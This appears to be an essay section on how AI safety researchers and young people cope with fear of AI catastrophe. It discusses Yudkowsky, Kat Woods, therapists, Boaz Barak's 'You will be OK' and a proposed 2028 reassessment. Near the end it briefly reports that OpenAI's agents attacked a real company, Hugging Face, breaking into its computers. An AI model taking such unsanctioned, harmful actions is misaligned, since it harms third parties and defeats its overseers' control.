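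He also notices that certainty can be comforting. Bad news hurts less when there is no hope left to lose, so people are tempted to raise their p(doom). Ruby put his own at perhaps 90–95% and tries not to let it creep up. Someone who drifts from 90% to 99% because it feels calmer has cut their estimated odds of survival from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, without learning anything about AI.

### Deciding to stay sane

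Journalists sometimes ask Eliezer Yudkowsky how he copes with expecting everyone to die. He gave a full answer in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), although he expected it to help almost nobody.

His first method comes from writing fiction. The character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, so he would not choose to write that character or to be him. He says he began making such choices at about nine, when he decided not to become the dramatic figure a lazy author would make of a clever child.

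The second method is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He later understood his mistake and changed his policies, but saw no reason to dramatise his regret when there was work to do. He sympathises with President Truman, who was angry when the physicist Robert Oppenheimer came to him full of remorse about the atomic bomb.

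The third is simply to decide to stay sane. To explain how, he describes getting out of bed by picturing himself getting up in a few moments, then letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't persuading himself of anything false. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself breaking down. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that it would be natural to go mad may be rehearsing it. He doesn't extend this to all suffering. A burnt hand hurts regardless of what the person expects, and someone whose brain chemistry has gone wrong may need medication.

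Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the essay, said such advice had helped him. He had noticed he was becoming melodramatic about the risk and found he could choose not to be.

Other commenters were less satisfied. Kaj Sotala objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. A man who has always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world no longer knows what a sensible life looks like if the world is about to end. One person replied that he could plan to sit still and die quietly, which is already better than going mad, and change the plan when he thinks of a better one. Someone else suggested that he care about the good he does now instead of what will outlast him, which is more useful because it gives him something to do right away.

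An AI researcher wrote that he had no plans to go mad but was pretty anxious about everyone dying. He had trouble sleeping when he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, before bed. His girlfriend suggested a connection, and he slept well again after he stopped reading it. He pointed out that nothing in the essay would have helped him with this. Ruby's rule would allow him to stop reading the book, since being tired would not make him better at preventing a catastrophe.

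One commenter doubted that people need any special method to stay sane. He had no statistics, but he knew of many people who thought AI might kill everyone soon and carried on with their lives. Spencer Greenberg's survey is consistent with this, since very few of his respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. If most people stay sane anyway, Yudkowsky cannot easily tell whether his three methods keep him sane.

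### When hopelessness is information

Kat Woods, who writes on the EA Forum, treats hopelessness as a possible sign that something is wrong with the work. She thinks burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope, not long hours. She has known many people who took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem.

A person who feels hopeless about AI safety should first ask whether she feels hopeless about other things too, such as her friendships or her plans for the summer. If she does, depression is probably colouring her view of AI. If she feels hopeless only about AI safety, the feeling may be informative. She can also compare when she became pessimistic about AI with when she began to feel miserable. If she put low odds on success for years while feeling fine, she should look for another cause of her misery.

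Anyone who decides that their project is too unlikely to help should stop working on it. If the project is a long shot but still worth trying, Woods suggests choosing a version they would enjoy even if it fails. For instance, a researcher who likes building things might run experiments on oversight methods instead of writing theory.

This is a useful correction to Ruby and Yudkowsky, who mostly advise people on how to carry on. A researcher can become so good at tolerating dread that she spends four years on a project she was right to dread. But it is difficult to tell alone whether the project or depression is causing the hopelessness. Ruby points out that depression makes all predictions gloomier, so a depressed researcher may rate her project as worthless and conclude that her feelings were accurate. Woods also says that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to help if hopelessness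 is the problem. That is risky advice for someone who can't tell whether she is depressed, and she should ask a doctor before resigning.

Some of her other suggestions would change beliefs as well as moods. She recommends making hopeful friends and spending one to three minutes a day imagining that the plan works, perhaps while brushing one's teeth. She also suggests asking hopeless friends to talk about their hopelessness less, without abandoning them. That request seems harmless, and it may even improve the friendship if the friends have been going over the same fears every week. Choosing friends for their hopefulness is riskier, because shared optimism can mislead people as easily as shared gloom. Someone who does so could still get their estimates from people who disagree with those friends.

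### Therapists and support groups

One psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described six typical clients, changing the details so that nobody could recognise them. An engineer at a company that fights ageing quits because AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing without him, and he wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth. An anxious woman gets worse because her own therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. The other four have troubles that depend less on the forecast:

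- a scientist whose whole life has become AI safety, and whose family are only mildly curious about it
- a student who burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work
- a graduate whom every organisation rejects
- an academic who finds the arguments for extinction risk sound but loses confidence when famous colleagues call such people weirdos

A therapist's examples can't show how common each problem is, but these fit the surveys, in which jobs, overwork and isolation caused much of the distress.

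The anxious woman's case shows why a therapist's knowledge of the field can matter. She needs a therapist who won't spend the session disputing her p(doom). Oncology counsellors routinely work this way with patients whose fears are realistic. The therapist doesn't need to share her p(doom), and one who did might mistake an anxiety disorder for good judgment.

A forum post from 2026 argues that staff under non-disclosure agreements, or working with information that could be dangerous if it spread, can't tell an outside therapist what is troubling them. One reader asked whether any company forbids staff from discussing such things with a therapist. Even if one does, a researcher can talk about dread and sleeplessness without describing the models she tests.

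The same post calls for much more help of this kind, for two reasons besides kindness. First, the field has few experienced people, and each one who burns out takes years of knowledge with them. Second, the author fears that a few desperate people will do something harmful. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the author noticed people beginning to say that they were in "the endgame", and expects that mood to spread.

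Another reader worried about who would provide the help. Citing a criticism in the magazine *Asterisk*, they said that people in the rationalist community around LessWrong often get their research colleagues and their emotional support from the same small group, which is "a recipe for a cult". Jessica Taylor's account of her time around MIRI gives this objection weight. A junior researcher whose manager also runs her support group can't safely say that she has stopped believing in the project. If everyone in the group has the same forecast and the same employer, nobody is likely to notice when her hopelessness comes from illness rather than a realistic assessment.

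Colleagues do understand the work, and many of Greenberg's respondents had found it helpful to talk to people they knew. As a sensible compromise, organisations could pay for outside help without learning who uses it, and support groups could mix people from different fields. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity with roots in the EA movement, runs online groups in which a trained peer leads members through several weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy exercises. An alignment researcher might be in a group with someone who works on malaria and worries just as much about never doing enough.

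Research on similar programmes is encouraging. In 2010 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 21 trials, with 810 participants, that compared guided self-help for anxiety and depression with face-to-face therapy, and found almost no difference in results. The guides in those trials often had more training than a volunteer, and the participants were not people who expected the world to end. Still, a group that works through set exercises is less likely to keep repeating the same worries than friends who meet to share their fears.

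The EA Forum post *Here, have a calmness video* suggests that people often panic because those around them are panicking, and it offers a video to spread calm instead. Its author adds that a forum's readers can seem more frightened than they are, because only frightened people have a reason to post.

### "You will be OK"

*Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (Parv Mahajan, 2025) describes growing up with short timelines. Over one semester, the AI model Claude went from not understanding Mahajan's homework to solving it easily. He stopped attending lectures because he could no longer justify the time. Students in the row ahead of him ignored the professor and wrote to hiring managers, hoping to escape "the permanent underclass", their name for people AI leaves without work or wealth. For months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because the world might end. He still mourns,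 but he also feels lucky to be alive at a time when his work might matter so much.

The essay moved many readers, including one who was 15 and didn't know whether to prepare for exams. It worried Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI. He commented that Mahajan was extremely likely to live through his thirties and forties, and probably past 100. Then he wrote a reply to young people in general.

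In *You will be OK*, Barak (2026) argues that governments and companies should worry about a catastrophe even if it is improbable, but that individuals mostly shouldn't. If there is some chance of doom they can't affect, they should concentrate on the futures in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians lived with the possibility of nuclear war for decades and still went about their lives. Where individuals have some control, they should take ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then stop thinking about the risk. He says this also applies to people like him, whose job is to reduce the danger.

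Many of the replies were about the title. One commenter pointed out that "you will be OK" is a claim about the future, while most of the post is about how to live, and that a belief being useful doesn't make it true. Barak clarified on the day he published that he was predicting AI would most likely improve life enormously, and proposing that people live day to day as if it will. He admitted that a longer title saying this would have been more accurate, but kept the short one.

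This leaves his estimate unclear. "Extremely likely", in the comment to Mahajan, is much stronger than the post's "most likely outcome", which he describes as only one of many. A reader reasonably asked him to put a number on "extremely likely", because a frightened student would plan differently at 55% than at 98%.

Barak's argument about control holds for worrying about catastrophe but not for making plans. Suppose a student is choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job near her family that she would enjoy from the first day. The doctorate is worth 10 to her if no catastrophe happens before she finishes and nothing otherwise, while the job and being near her family are worth 8 in either case. If she ignores a 30% chance of catastrophe, she will choose the doctorate. If she counts it, the doctorate is worth 7 and she should choose the job, even though she can't change the 30%. A commenter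 who had worked with hospice patients similarly argued that people need honest expectations because they can reasonably put family ahead of career for a while based on their p(doom).

Another commenter also objected to the comparison with nuclear war. They thought people had wrongly assumed that such a war either wouldn't happen or would kill everyone, and that countries had neglected simple preparations that could have saved many lives. The same could be true of AI, since there are many outcomes between utopia and extinction.

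Others objected that the reassurance came from someone in a comfortable position. One young reader compared it to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach, as a tsunami approached, that they would be fine. Barak agreed that he was comfortable, but said that if the danger was extinction, his hill was a two-inch mound of sand. That answers the objection only for extinction, because a professor with savings is much safer than a student if AI takes away entry-level jobs.

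A MIRI employee pressed Barak on this. The employee said that young people were responding less to a small chance of doom than to the uncertainty itself, and that experts disagreed so much that nobody could tell them what to study or how to earn a living. Barak conceded that he had perhaps not addressed their most important worries. He thought a better safety net would become possible if AI brought much faster economic growth, but he left open whether politicians would provide one. The employee remained much more pessimistic about governments and companies. They ended by thanking each other, which is rare in these arguments.

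Mahajan also replied, saying that he had not meant to sound resigned and intended "to win in worlds where winning is possible". He thought people could take the danger seriously, even emotionally, while staying productive and happy. Barak agreed that people should do what they can and not dwell on the rest. Their forecasts were very different, but their advice to a 20-year-old about daily life was much the same. Barak could have given that advice without the promise in his title, which would have made it useful to readers who think he is wrong about AI.

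### A date for changing course

In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed a date for the community to reconsider its whole focus on doom. Its author, Michael "Valentine" Smith, helped found CFAR and has since left the community. He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

He compares talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really looping. His parents had lived through a series of predicted disasters, including air that would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they met each new one with "this again". He also thinks fear is a poor long-term motive. Alarm helps people escape from a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm only leaves them exhausted as well as trapped. He would like the community to describe a future it wants, and compares this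 to offering a colourful whisk to a toddler who is about to chew a toxic marker, so that she gives up the marker more easily.

If January 2028 "feels basically like it does today", he wants people to stop and ask whether emotional work has become more urgent than strategy. He chose the date because by then people could compare *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, with what had actually happened.

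Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period. About 80% of the forecasts people had registered gave no reason to change course in 2028. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, gave only a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of that year. A quiet 2028 would therefore be weak evidence for Valentine's theory that the alarm is mostly projected fear. If someone gives the theory even odds, and thinks a quiet 2028 is certain if it is true and 80% likely if it is false, then seeing one should raise their confidence in the theory from 50% to only 56%.

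Valentine said he hadn't known that people's timelines were that long, and a critic in the same discussion later understood that he no longer supported the policy. Other commenters pointed out that a late superintelligence could be just as dangerous as an early one. One thought he had the order backwards, since people should relax now and sprint as the end gets near. Another suggested a check that doesn't require waiting, which is to see whether the community discusses dates far more than its decisions require. If it does, emotion is probably part of the reason, because timelines matter to strategy but matter even more to people drawn to stories about doom.

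By the autumn of 2026, the world felt quite different from June 2025. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training, and politicians were proposing laws. Unless most of this is reversed in the next fifteen months, the condition for Valentine's pause will not be met.

But he also expected things to look steadily more dire, and wanted a way to distinguish real deterioration from the Shepard tone. The attack on Hugging Face helps distinguish the two, because a community frightening itself would produce more frightened posts, not a break-in to somebody else's computers. The attack doesn't show that extinction is likely or that *AI 2027* has its dates right, and it doesn't explain why any particular person is afraid.

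His doubts about frightening people are harder to settle. In 2026, after two decades, warnings reached voters and politicians, partly because of the agents' behaviour. This looks like success, but it is still unknown whether any resulting laws will make AI safer.

One commenter asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to relax when they could do so now without giving up any useful work. The commenter had become happier and more productive after getting over the despair of learning about such risks. Getting over it took about a decade, though, and many pessimists expect to have less time than that.
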